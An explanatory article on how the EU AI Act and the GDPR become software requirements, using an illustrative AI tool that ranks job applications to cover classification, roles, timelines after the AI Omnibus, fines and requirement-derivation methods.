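# The EU AI Act and the GDPR as Sources of Software Requirements for AI Systems

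## The two laws and the engineer's place in them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are European Union laws that apply directly in all member states. The AI Act dates from 2024 and sets rules for AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 and sets rules for organisations that handle information about identifiable people. A company with no office in Europe can fall under both if it serves the European market.

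The AI Act and the GDPR leave open many decisions that a software specification would settle, and making those decisions is much of the work of requirements engineering under these laws. For example, the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Someone has to choose the number, defend the choice, build to it and keep proof that the system reached it.

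### A product law and a rights law

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. Before selling such a product, a manufacturer must check it against a list of essential requirements, document the check, sign a declaration that the product complies and attach the CE mark. European technical standards set out the requirements in more detail. Authorities monitor the market and can order the withdrawal of products that don't comply.

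The AI Act adds risk categories to this pattern. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest design and documentation duties on high-risk AI systems, which Article 6 identifies. Chatbots and generators of synthetic content are subject to duties to inform people. Companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate duties. Most other software that uses AI is subject to very few duties.

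The GDPR is built around the person the data is about, whom it calls the data subject. It regulates processing, which covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, reading, sorting and deleting it. For each purpose, the organisation needs one of six legal bases, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It may collect only the data that the purpose requires. Special category data, on matters such as health, ethnic origin or religion, get stricter protection. Data subjects can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected, complain to a data protection authority and sue for compensation. Processing usually needs no prior approval, but the organisation must be able to demonstrate at any time that it complies.

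*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the two laws as having "different regulatory logics", with the AI Act based on product safety and the GDPR on fundamental rights. This contrast is broadly right but easy to overstate, because the AI Act also protects rights. For example, software that sorts job applications injures nobody physically, but the Act classes it as high-risk because it can unfairly shut people out of work.

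For an engineer, the more useful difference is that the AI Act regulates systems, while the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. Suppose a company sells one release of a program to fifty employers. Under the AI Act, that is one system with one set of technical documentation. Under the GDPR, each employer processes data for its own vacancies and may have its own legal basis and retention period. The timing differs too. The AI Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, whereas the GDPR applies as soon as a developer copies a real CV into a test folder.

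When an AI system handles personal data, both laws apply. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so complying with one law does not ensure compliance with the other.

### The ranking tool and who answers for it

For example, a software company might sell employers a tool for ranking job applications. Applicants send the employer a CV and a cover letter. The tool passes their text and the job description to a large language model that another company runs. The model returns a score for each application, and the tool sorts the applications by score. A recruiter at the employer sees a shortlist of, say, the top 20 out of 400 and decides whom to interview. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses, includes tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates.

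The AI Act assigns its duties mainly to two roles. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Here that is the software company, even though it did not train the language model. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional activity, in this case the employer. The recruiter acts for the employer and has no separate role.

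The GDPR has two roles of its own: the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The employer is normally the controller because it chooses to use the tool to fill a vacancy. As long as the software company only runs the tool on the employer's instructions, it is a processor and needs a written contract with the employer that sets out those instructions.

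A provider under the AI Act is not always a processor under the GDPR. Suppose the software company's product team keeps the applications and trains the next version of the ranking system on them. The company is now processing the data for its own purpose, and Article 28 of the GDPR treats a processor that decides the purpose of processing as a controller for that processing. The company's role under the AI Act stays the same, but it now needs its own legal basis and has to inform applicants who may never have heard of it. Those applicants can also send it their requests for access or deletion.

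A contract that labels the company a processor does not settle its role, which under the GDPR depends on who actually makes the decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied this principle to training data in July. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) call for a case-by-case analysis of who is a controller, joint controller or processor when several organisations help to assemble a training set. The guidelines are a consultation version and concern data from the open web, but the same roles apply to a folder of CVs. The ranking tool could also involve joint control, for instance if the software company and several employers agreed to pool their applicant data.

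### How a legal duty reaches a developer

All these duties bind organisations, so if a developer writes a faulty filter, the authorities pursue the company. Someone still has to carry out each duty, and it reaches them in more than one way.

Within the software company, legal requirements reach engineers mainly through the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. This system must include written procedures for controlling and verifying the design, and it must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Legal requirements also reach engineers through customers. Article 25 of the GDPR obliges controllers to build data protection into their processing, but it does not bind a company merely because that company makes the software. A controller such as an employer cannot delete personal data if its software does not allow it,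 so it writes a deletion function into the contract, and the engineers receive the legal duty as a customer's feature request.

That deletion function illustrates the working vocabulary. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may keep data in identifiable form no longer than is necessary for its purposes. "Necessary" is an *open term*, a legal word whose exact meaning the text does not fix and someone must decide. Here the employer must decide. Rejected applicants sometimes bring discrimination claims, and the employer will want the file if one does, so it decides to keep files for 180 days after the vacancy closes (again an illustrative figure).

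An engineer can now write a *requirement*, a statement of what the system must do. In this case, the tool must delete every application, with its extracted text and score, 180 days after the employer closes the vacancy. An *acceptance criterion* is a condition, set in advance, that shows whether the system meets the requirement. For example, with the test clock at day 181, a search of the database, the file store and the search index must find no trace of a test applicant. *Evidence* is the record that lets an outsider check this, such as a dated test report that identifies the software version. *Traceability* means recorded links from Article 5 of the GDPR to the requirement, then to the deletion job in the code, the test and its result.

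The links earn their keep later. Suppose a developer adds a cache that stores the language model's answers. With the links in place, the developer can see that a deletion duty covers this kind of data and that the existing test never looks in the new cache. (It never looked in the backups either, which a careful reviewer would have caught.)

A passed test shows that the tool deletes files after 180 days, but engineers tend to underrate the fact that it doesn't show whether 180 days was a defensible reading of "necessary". A data protection authority can rule against the employer on that point even if every test passes, so the reasons for choosing 180 days belong in the record next to the test result.

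### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers commonly call the AI Omnibus, amended the Act to postpone them. The reasons given in its recitals are that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and companies faced higher costs as a result.

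Secondary accounts disagree about when the EU adopted the AI Omnibus. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (the member states' governments) did so on 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 8 July as the date of signature. The law's title in the Official Journal, which carries the authentic text, also uses 8 July. The Journal published the law on 24 July, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

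| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty on AI literacy, the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including duties to inform people about chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; end of a grace period for marking synthetic content |
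| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The postponed AI Act requirements will apply to the ranking tool from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the postponed uses and rightly warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause. The GDPR already applies to every job application the tool reads. The AI literacy duty also applies now, although the AI Omnibus softened it. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

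The Act also has a grace rule for systems already on the market. If the software company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes "significant changes" to that design. A product built on another company's language model probably cannot stay the same for twenty years, as a lift can. Planning a release date around this rule is therefore a gamble, because the amended article does not define when a change becomes significant. If the company intends the tool for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 whether or not it changes the design.

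The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sole supervision of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The ranking tool runs on another company's model, so a national authority will normally supervise it. Small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which previously only the very smallest companies could do. The Omnibus also widens the permission to use special category data to find and correct bias. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes in the text of the Act, with additions in green and deletions in red.

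### Fines

Both laws cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, generally whichever is higher.

| Law | Breach | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Banned practices | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act | Most duties of providers and deployers, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act | Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
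| GDPR | Organisational duties, such as security and record-keeping | €10 million or 2% |
| GDPR | Basic principles, legal basis, rights of data subjects | €20 million or 4% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act caps fines at the *lower* of the two figures rather than the higher. The AI Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger firms, except where they engage in banned practices. The GDPR has no such relief. A hypothetical software company with 150 staff and a turnover of €40 million risks at most 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million, for breaching the high-risk rules. For training on applications without a legal basis, it risks up to €20 million, half a year's revenue.

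Fines under both laws must be proportionate, so no authority is likely to fine a company of this size close to that maximum. The company may worry more about other powers. A data protection authority can order it to stop processing personal data, and an authority under the AI Act can have the tool withdrawn from the market. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how fines under the GDPR relate to other corrective powers.

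### What is still moving

The AI Omnibus began as one half of a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. The changes to the AI Act are now law, while those to the GDPR are still a proposal.

The proposal, as the Commission drafted it, would confirm that a company may rely on its legitimate interests to develop and run AI with personal data, subject to safeguards. Companies would have to report a data breach to the authority only when it puts people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The most contested change was to treat information as personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person. If the ranking tool replaced applicants' names with codes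 before sending their CVs to the language model, the company running the model might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The member states have rejected that last idea. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they keep the present definition. They would instead clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, the technique of replacing names with codes, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports.

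The member states side with the Commission on AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), describes their position as opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy. The privacy campaign group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The member states have adopted only a negotiating position, although noyb writes that they "passed" a change to the GDPR. The GDPR stays as it is until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text, and talks in Parliament have stalled. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported on 7 December that they had paused because of divisions inside the EPP, the largest political group. Svenskt Näringsliv is a Swedish business federation lobbying for the simplification, so it has little reason to exaggerate the obstacle.

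The Commission and the EDPB have also promised joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* in June 2026 that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, had told a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. As of early December, no draft appeared to have been published. For now, the software company has to work out the overlaps from the two texts. Noting which requirements rest on its own reading would help it know which to revisit when the guidelines arrive.

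## Deciding which duties apply to a system

The AI Act leaves it to providers to classify their own systems. An authority may look at the result later and disagree, so the software company needs a record of how it reached each answer. It can take the questions in this order:

| Question | Provision | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Article 3(1) | If not, the Act does not apply |
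| Do the Act's scope rules cover it? | Article 2 | If not, the Act does not apply |
| Is the practice banned? | Article 5 | If so, the company must drop it |
| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment? | Article 6(1), Annex I | If so, it is high-risk |
| Does its purpose include a listed use? | Article 6(2), Annex III | If so, it is high-risk unless exempt |
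| Does an exemption apply, with no profiling of people? | Article 6(3) | If so, it is not high-risk, but the provider must document and register it |
| Does it interact with people, generate content, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data? | Article 50 | If so, duties to inform people apply, whether or not it is high-risk |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, offer the most detailed help with these questions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But market surveillance authorities will probably start from them, so a company that departs from them should record why.

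As of early December, the Commission did not appear to have adopted a final version. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and promised the final text by the end of the year. Until the Commission adopts that text, each answer that relies on the draft should include the draft's date.

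### The written purpose as an engineering document

Most decisions about which duties apply depend on the system's *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The definition relies on what the provider specifies in the instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation, so a sales page is evidence of the intended purpose.

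If a provider vaguely presents its product as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. For example, terms of service that forbid recruitment do not exclude that use if the product's demo video shows someone sorting CVs.

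The statement of purpose deserves the same care as an interface specification, with an owner, a version number and a review before each release. For the ranking tool, it might read as follows (the details are illustrative):

> The tool reads CVs and cover letters in English and German, scores them against a job description and ranks them for trained recruiters, who decide whom to interview. It is not for decisions about promotion, dismissal or pay.

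An engineer can use every part of this. Testers learn from it which languages to cover, and designers learn who will read the scores. The company can also check its marketing against it. If a salesperson demonstrates the tool on internal promotions, the company is offering a use that it has excluded in writing and never tested.

Customers can change a system's purpose too. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to an employer that sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

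### Scope and bans

The key word in the definition of an AI system is "infers", which means that the system must work out from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A language model that scores cover letters clearly does this, but a fixed rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence does not. Simple statistical tools are harder to classify. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) points out that the guidelines do not define that phrase.

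Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers anywhere that sell into the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is for use inside it, so a recruitment agency in Zurich that runs the ranking tool for a client in Munich is within scope. The exclusions include military uses, systems built solely for scientific research, and private, non-professional use.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine banned practices. The one closest to recruitment is emotion recognition in the workplace, which means inferring emotions from biometric data. The Commission counts facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text, so judging the tone of a cover letter would fall outside this ban. If the software company added a feature that rated applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in a video interview, the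 product could move from the high-risk class to the banned one.

The ninth ban, on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, is not limited to systems intended to produce such material. A provider also breaches it if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of an image generator therefore needs test results, as well as a statement of purpose, to determine whether Article 5 prohibits the system.

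### Regulated products and safety components

Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products regulated by other EU safety laws, or safety components of such products. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an outside body checks it before sale. Some of these safety laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards skip the outside check. The European Commission says that taking this option does not change the AI system's class.

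The AI Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component counts if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Under the amended definition, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

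The change is smaller than that list suggests, because the next paragraph still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's example is software that tunes a household gas appliance to burn efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave a room cold or raise the bill. The Commission wrote this under the older definition, but the example appears to hold after the amendment.

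The classification is less clear when a failure could damage only property, because the definition mentions property but the paragraph that brings systems back into the class does not.

The developer of such a component needs a failure analysis as well as a statement of purpose, because the provider controls the stated purpose but has much less control over what happens when the component fails.

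The Omnibus made two further changes to this route. First, a product no longer meets the condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health or safety. Second, the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

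### Listed uses and the exemptions

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, credit, policing and employment. The list is exhaustive, although the European Commission can amend it. The Commission reads it broadly in recruitment. It covers a system that evaluates candidates if the system "appreciably influences" the hiring decision, for example by laying out a shortlist, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

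In the Commission's view, having a recruiter always make the final choice does not affect whether the use is a listed one, because human review does not change the system's purpose. Human involvement can matter at the next step, but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

That step is Article 6(3), which exempts systems that perform one of four kinds of task. The European Commission interprets all four narrowly:

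| Exempt task | Example within it | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring applications, or marking documents as "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
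| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions an official will need | Recommending how to decide the case |

None of these exemptions is available if the system profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. The people profiled do not have to be the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from an employer's past hiring patterns, which could qualify it for an exemption. But the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling, so it is not exempt.

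Dividing the software into parts does not avoid the classification. Suppose one AI agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third drafts the shortlist. The European Commission treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The extraction agent therefore loses any exemption it might have had on its own. It could keep the exemption only if it were genuinely separable and did not feed such a decision. The classification file should therefore include a diagram that traces each component's output to the recruiter's screen.

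A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before release. The Commission expects the assessment to cover the system's intended purpose, the listed use it falls under, the exemption claimed and the reasons for it, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database, though the Omnibus simplified the entry. An authority can ask for the assessment at any time, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the high-risk rules.

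### Whether personal data are involved

Whether the GDPR applies has to be decided separately, because it depends on the processing of personal data and not on the AI Act's categories or on whether the software uses AI. For example, a script that converts CVs to PDF processes personal data even though it is not high-risk under the AI Act, while a pressure monitor in a boiler can be high-risk without processing any personal data.

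The ranking tool obviously processes personal data, but it is more useful to an engineer to answer the question for each data store and each transfer, including the one to the language model, than for the whole product. CVs contain personal data about referees as well as applicants. Recruiters' accounts and activity logs also contain personal data, as do error reports that quote a line from an application. A file that replaces an applicant's name with a code is still subject to the GDPR for an employer that can match the code to the name.

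This inventory is worth making before the company claims an exemption from the AI Act. A system that processes no personal data cannot be profiling anyone, but if it does process personal data, the company has to check whether the system evaluates people.

### How practitioners coped with the questions

Schnitzer and colleagues, researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, turned Articles 2, 3(1), 5, 6 and 50 of the AI Act into an online questionnaire with definitions and worked examples. Two legal experts checked its logic. The researchers then tested the questionnaire at one company with more than 100,000 employees. They watched 11 people apply it to AI systems from their own work. Later, 67 people used it without an observer while the software logged their clicks.

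Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the question on other EU product law and third-party assessment. The observed users had also struggled with it. A full answer requires knowledge of some 20 laws, each with its own product definitions and procedures. Some terms are also defined differently in different laws, so someone who knows "safety component" from the Machinery Regulation can apply the wrong definition without noticing.

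Users were more confident when they could clearly state their system's purpose, and those with broad or unfinished systems often struggled. When considering the banned practices, several of the observed users thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was meant to do, and often misclassified it as a result.

The study measured reported difficulty, confidence and use of the help material, but not how many people reached the correct classification. The researchers mention seeing mistakes but give no error rate, and some of the 46 users who reported no difficulty may have been wrong without realising it. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that examples and prompts make classification more accurate, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it. None of the 11 observed systems was for recruitment, so product law may be prominent partly because the workforce was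 industrial.

Access to an expert got the highest rating in the questionnaire, but only 9% of the unobserved users clicked to see an expert's contact details. Users consulted definitions and examples most often. The researchers called for an official catalogue of classified systems, which the Commission's draft guidelines now partly provide.

### Classifying the ranking tool and its relatives

The ranking tool is an AI system because a language model infers the scores. The Act covers it because the software company sells it to employers in the EU. As described, the tool involves no banned practice and is not part of a regulated product. Annex III lists analysing job applications and evaluating candidates. No exemption applies, because scoring people's suitability for a job from their personal data is profiling. The tool is therefore high-risk. The European Commission describes an almost identical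 product, with scores, a "top 5" list and recruiters who can override it, and also classifies it as high-risk.

Article 50 probably adds little at present, since applicants never deal with the tool directly. It would add more if a chatbot questioned them about gaps in their CVs.

A similar product can fall into a different class if it does something else with the same material. These are examples from the Commission's draft:

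| Function | Class |
|---|---|
| Labels candidates "high fit" or "low fit" without a numerical score | High-risk |
| Searches CVs and shortlists matches on criteria the recruiter enters | High-risk |
| Drafts a job description and chooses the required qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Drafts a job description from the recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt, narrow procedural task |
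| Converts CV formats or sorts degrees into standard categories, without weighing them | Exempt, preparatory task |
| Flags discriminatory wording in a job advertisement | Outside Annex III |

In its *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald offers employers a rule of thumb. A tool that materially influences a decision about someone's career is likely to be high-risk, while a purely logistical or informational tool is likely to be outside the high-risk class or exempt. The rule works for quick sorting, but the difficult cases fall between these two types of tool.

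Suppose the software company sells a second product that copies each applicant's degrees, job titles and dates into a table, in the order the applications arrived. It doesn't score or recommend applicants, and it isn't linked to the ranking tool. On the Commission's reading, it would probably be exempt as a preparatory task, and it would not be profiling, because it records facts about applicants without evaluating them. The company would still have to document and register the product and comply with the GDPR. Accuracy would also matter, because an applicant could miss out on an interview if the product omitted a degree.

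The exemption would be easy to lose. If the company added a button that used the model to hide applicants who don't match the recruiter's criteria, the product would start to resemble the CV search that the Commission classes as high-risk. A short summary of each applicant's strengths is less clear-cut, but the Commission places "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" in the high-risk class, and deciding what to leave out of a summary involves some judgement. The company could therefore require a new classification whenever a developer proposes a feature that scores, orders, labels, summarises or hides applicants. This is best done before anyone builds the feature, because a change of class would bring in the full set of high-risk duties.

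## Turning legal text into testable requirements

Once the software company knows which articles apply to its ranking tool, it has to turn them into requirements that developers can build and testers can check. Online compliance checkers help less at this stage because, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), they identify legal categories more readily than they assess the detailed duties that follow.

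A common shortcut is to copy the whole legal duty into the specification. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) sketches a specification for a tool that screens job applications, with the sample entry "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements". This entry is harmless as a note on the system's context, but a tester can't use it. Another entry says that a plain-language explanation must accompany each model decision. That is much closer to a requirement, because a tester can look for a decision that lacks an explanation.

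Researchers have not agreed on what a "legal requirement" is. *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (Ruohonen, 2025) examined 21 open-access papers that define or characterise the term and found no proper definition. Some papers treat legal requirements as functional, describing what the software does, and others as non-functional, like speed or security. The papers often claim that laws are vague and that engineers lack legal knowledge, but none backs these claims with robust empirical evidence. The sample is small, so better evidence may exist elsewhere.

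Ruohonen also points out that regulators, and possibly courts, have the final say on whether software meets a legal requirement. Because they may reject a team's reading of the law, it helps to record that reading separately from the legal text and the resulting requirement. The work then has six steps:

1. Split the provision into who must do what, to what, under which condition and with which exception.
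2. Follow the cross-references and add the conditions they contain.
3. Separate the terms that a tester can check directly from the open terms.
4. Decide what each open term means for this system, and record the reading, the reasons and who approved it.
5. Write the requirement and its acceptance criterion.
6. Link them to the design, the test and the evidence.

### Splitting a provision

The best-known method for the first two steps comes from US health privacy law. Breaux, Vail and Antón (2006), in *Towards Regulatory Compliance*, rewrote legal sentences as short statements with one actor, one verb and one object. One provision concerns a healthcare organisation that has agreed to a patient's request to restrict the use of their data. The organisation may not use or disclose the data, except if the patient needs emergency treatment. The sentence has two verbs, so it contains two duties.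 The duty not to disclose becomes:

> The organisation must not disclose the data if the patient requested a restriction AND the organisation agreed to it AND the patient does NOT need emergency treatment.

Splitting a sentence this way exposes gaps in it. For example, a patient's right "to have a denial reviewed" leaves out the reviewer, so the analyst has to identify them from elsewhere in the law. In the four sections that Breaux and colleagues analysed, their software flagged 28 such missing subjects.

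Breaux and Antón (2008), in *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements*, extended the method to the law's full set of rules on access to patient data. They extracted 300 rules from 55 pages and added a priority table, in which an exception becomes a separate rule that outranks the rule it limits. This matters when an exception brings new duties. For instance, an organisation that reports domestic abuse without the patient's agreement may have to notify the patient afterwards.

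Breaux and Antón recommend reading the whole text once, leaving a marked gap at each cross-reference, and filling the gaps on a second pass. Following each reference as it comes up leads to inconsistent results, because the analyst may not yet have worked through the rules it refers to.

Small words can considerably change the amount of work. One provision lists eight types of information, joined by "and", that an organisation may disclose. If "and" means all eight together, the engineer has one case to build. If the organisation may disclose only the minimum necessary, the user must be able to select any of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 combinations.

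The 300 rules contained 1,894 conditions and other constraints. About a third (626) needed further engineering before software could test them. Breaux and Antón also counted 431 that depend on someone's belief or professional judgement, such as a doctor's view that disclosure would endanger a patient. These proportions may not hold for the AI Act or the GDPR, but they show why extraction alone doesn't produce a specification. Language models can now do much of the extraction, as in the pipeline that *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes, but this limit remains.

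### Settling the open terms

A tester can directly check whether a system has a stop button, but a term like "appropriate" has to be interpreted first. For each such term, a useful record contains the team's interpretation, the facts and guidance behind it, the alternatives the team rejected, an event that would reopen the question, and the name of the person who approved the interpretation. Engineers can propose an interpretation, but someone accountable for the legal duty should approve it. That person is normally at the controller for GDPR duties and at the provider for the AI Act's design duties.

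The same kind of record can serve both laws. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses established GDPR practices, such as risk assessment and accountability records, as a reference for verifying AI Act duties.

Two published methods help to narrow an open term. In *The Grace Period Has Ended*, Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale propose GuideMe, a method for the GDPR with six steps of its own:

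1. Audit the personal data that the organisation holds.
2. Find the gaps between current practice and the law.
3. Choose privacy controls to close them.
4. Review the plan with everyone it affects.
5. Implement the controls.
6. Evaluate the result, and repeat the audit regularly.

GuideMe starts from what the organisation does with data, a step that Breaux and Antón's method leaves until later. It includes a catalogue of 40 privacy controls and a sentence template that links a GDPR provision to a business requirement, a scenario and a control. In one example, a university library identifies students by their fingerprints. The analysts find that this conflicts with the principle of collecting no more data than necessary, and replace the fingerprints with a digital credential that proves a person's entitlement without revealing anything else.

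Two IT analysts reviewed the resulting requirements and found them clear and traceable. They also noted that the requirements did not specify how to implement the controls, so testing was still necessary. "Implement access controls" identifies the kind of mechanism to build, but someone still has to decide who gets access.

*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) maps each high-risk duty in the Act to items in a product-quality model, a standard list of the qualities that good software should have. The model extends the one in ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard for AI systems. Article 14, on human oversight, maps to ten qualities, including "intervenability" and "user error protection". Engineers get more familiar terms to work with and can see which parts of the law their company's existing quality checks may already address.

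Kelly and colleagues then use contracts to divide the work among companies. Each company guarantees certain properties on the assumption that its suppliers deliver others, and those assumptions become the suppliers' technical requirements. In their example, a company that sells traffic-sign recognition to a carmaker needs the developer of the AI model to document how the model works.

Kelly and colleagues relied on their own judgement to make the mapping and did not measure how much of each article it covers. They acknowledge that qualities such as fairness and transparency lack precise metrics, so the mapping often replaces one open term with another. They also worked from the provisional political deal of December 2023. Their mapping correctly lists human oversight as Article 14, but their worked example calls it Article 15. Checking the links against the final text would catch errors like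 this.

### Two provisions taken apart

Article 25 of the GDPR contains two related duties. Data protection by design means building safeguards into the processing from the planning stage onwards. Data protection by default, in Article 25(2), concerns what happens if nobody changes the settings. Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act concerns a person's power to set aside a high-risk system's output. The AI Omnibus left this provision unchanged, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

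| Part | GDPR Article 25(2) | AI Act Article 14(4)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The controller | The provider |
| Must do what | Take measures that limit processing to necessary personal data | Supply the system so that the people overseeing it can decide for themselves |
| To what | Amount of data, extent of processing, storage period, access | Use of the system, and its output |
| Condition | By default | In any particular situation |
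| Exception | None to the main duty; people may choose to make their own data public | None |
| Cross-references | Articles 5 and 6, by implication | Article 14(1) to (3) |
| Open terms | "appropriate", "necessary" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

The opening words of the AI Act provision state how the system must reach the deployer, but not who must ensure this. Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, including this one.

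### First derivation: which fields and which users

The employer owes the duty under Article 25(2), but the software company chooses the tool's default settings. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) expect a controller that buys off-the-shelf software to assess it. The controller must also switch off functions that lack a legal basis or don't fit its purposes. If the tool ships with optional functions off, each employer has fewer functions to find and disable.

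"By default" is easy to test because the EDPB uses the term in its ordinary computing sense, the preselected value of a configurable setting. A tester can check those values in a fresh installation.

"Necessary" is an open term. GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces the wording, which allows by default "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose". The employer therefore has to state a purpose before it can judge necessity. Here the purpose is to decide whom to interview for one vacancy. The employer might record this reading (the details are illustrative):

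> To choose whom to interview, we need each applicant's name, email address, CV and cover letter. We do not need a date of birth, photograph or nationality. We can ask for a phone number once we invite someone. Only recruiters assigned to the vacancy need to read the applications.

The employer's head of recruitment approves the interpretation after taking advice from the employer's data protection officer. The software company then makes it the default in its product, and other employers can change it for their own purposes.

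This reading yields two requirements. The form for a new vacancy must collect only the four approved items, and only assigned recruiters may have access to the applications. Keeping them separate follows the checklist that Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale's reviewers used, which warns against combining two requirements. If a combined test failed, the result would not immediately show whether the form or the access rules were at fault.

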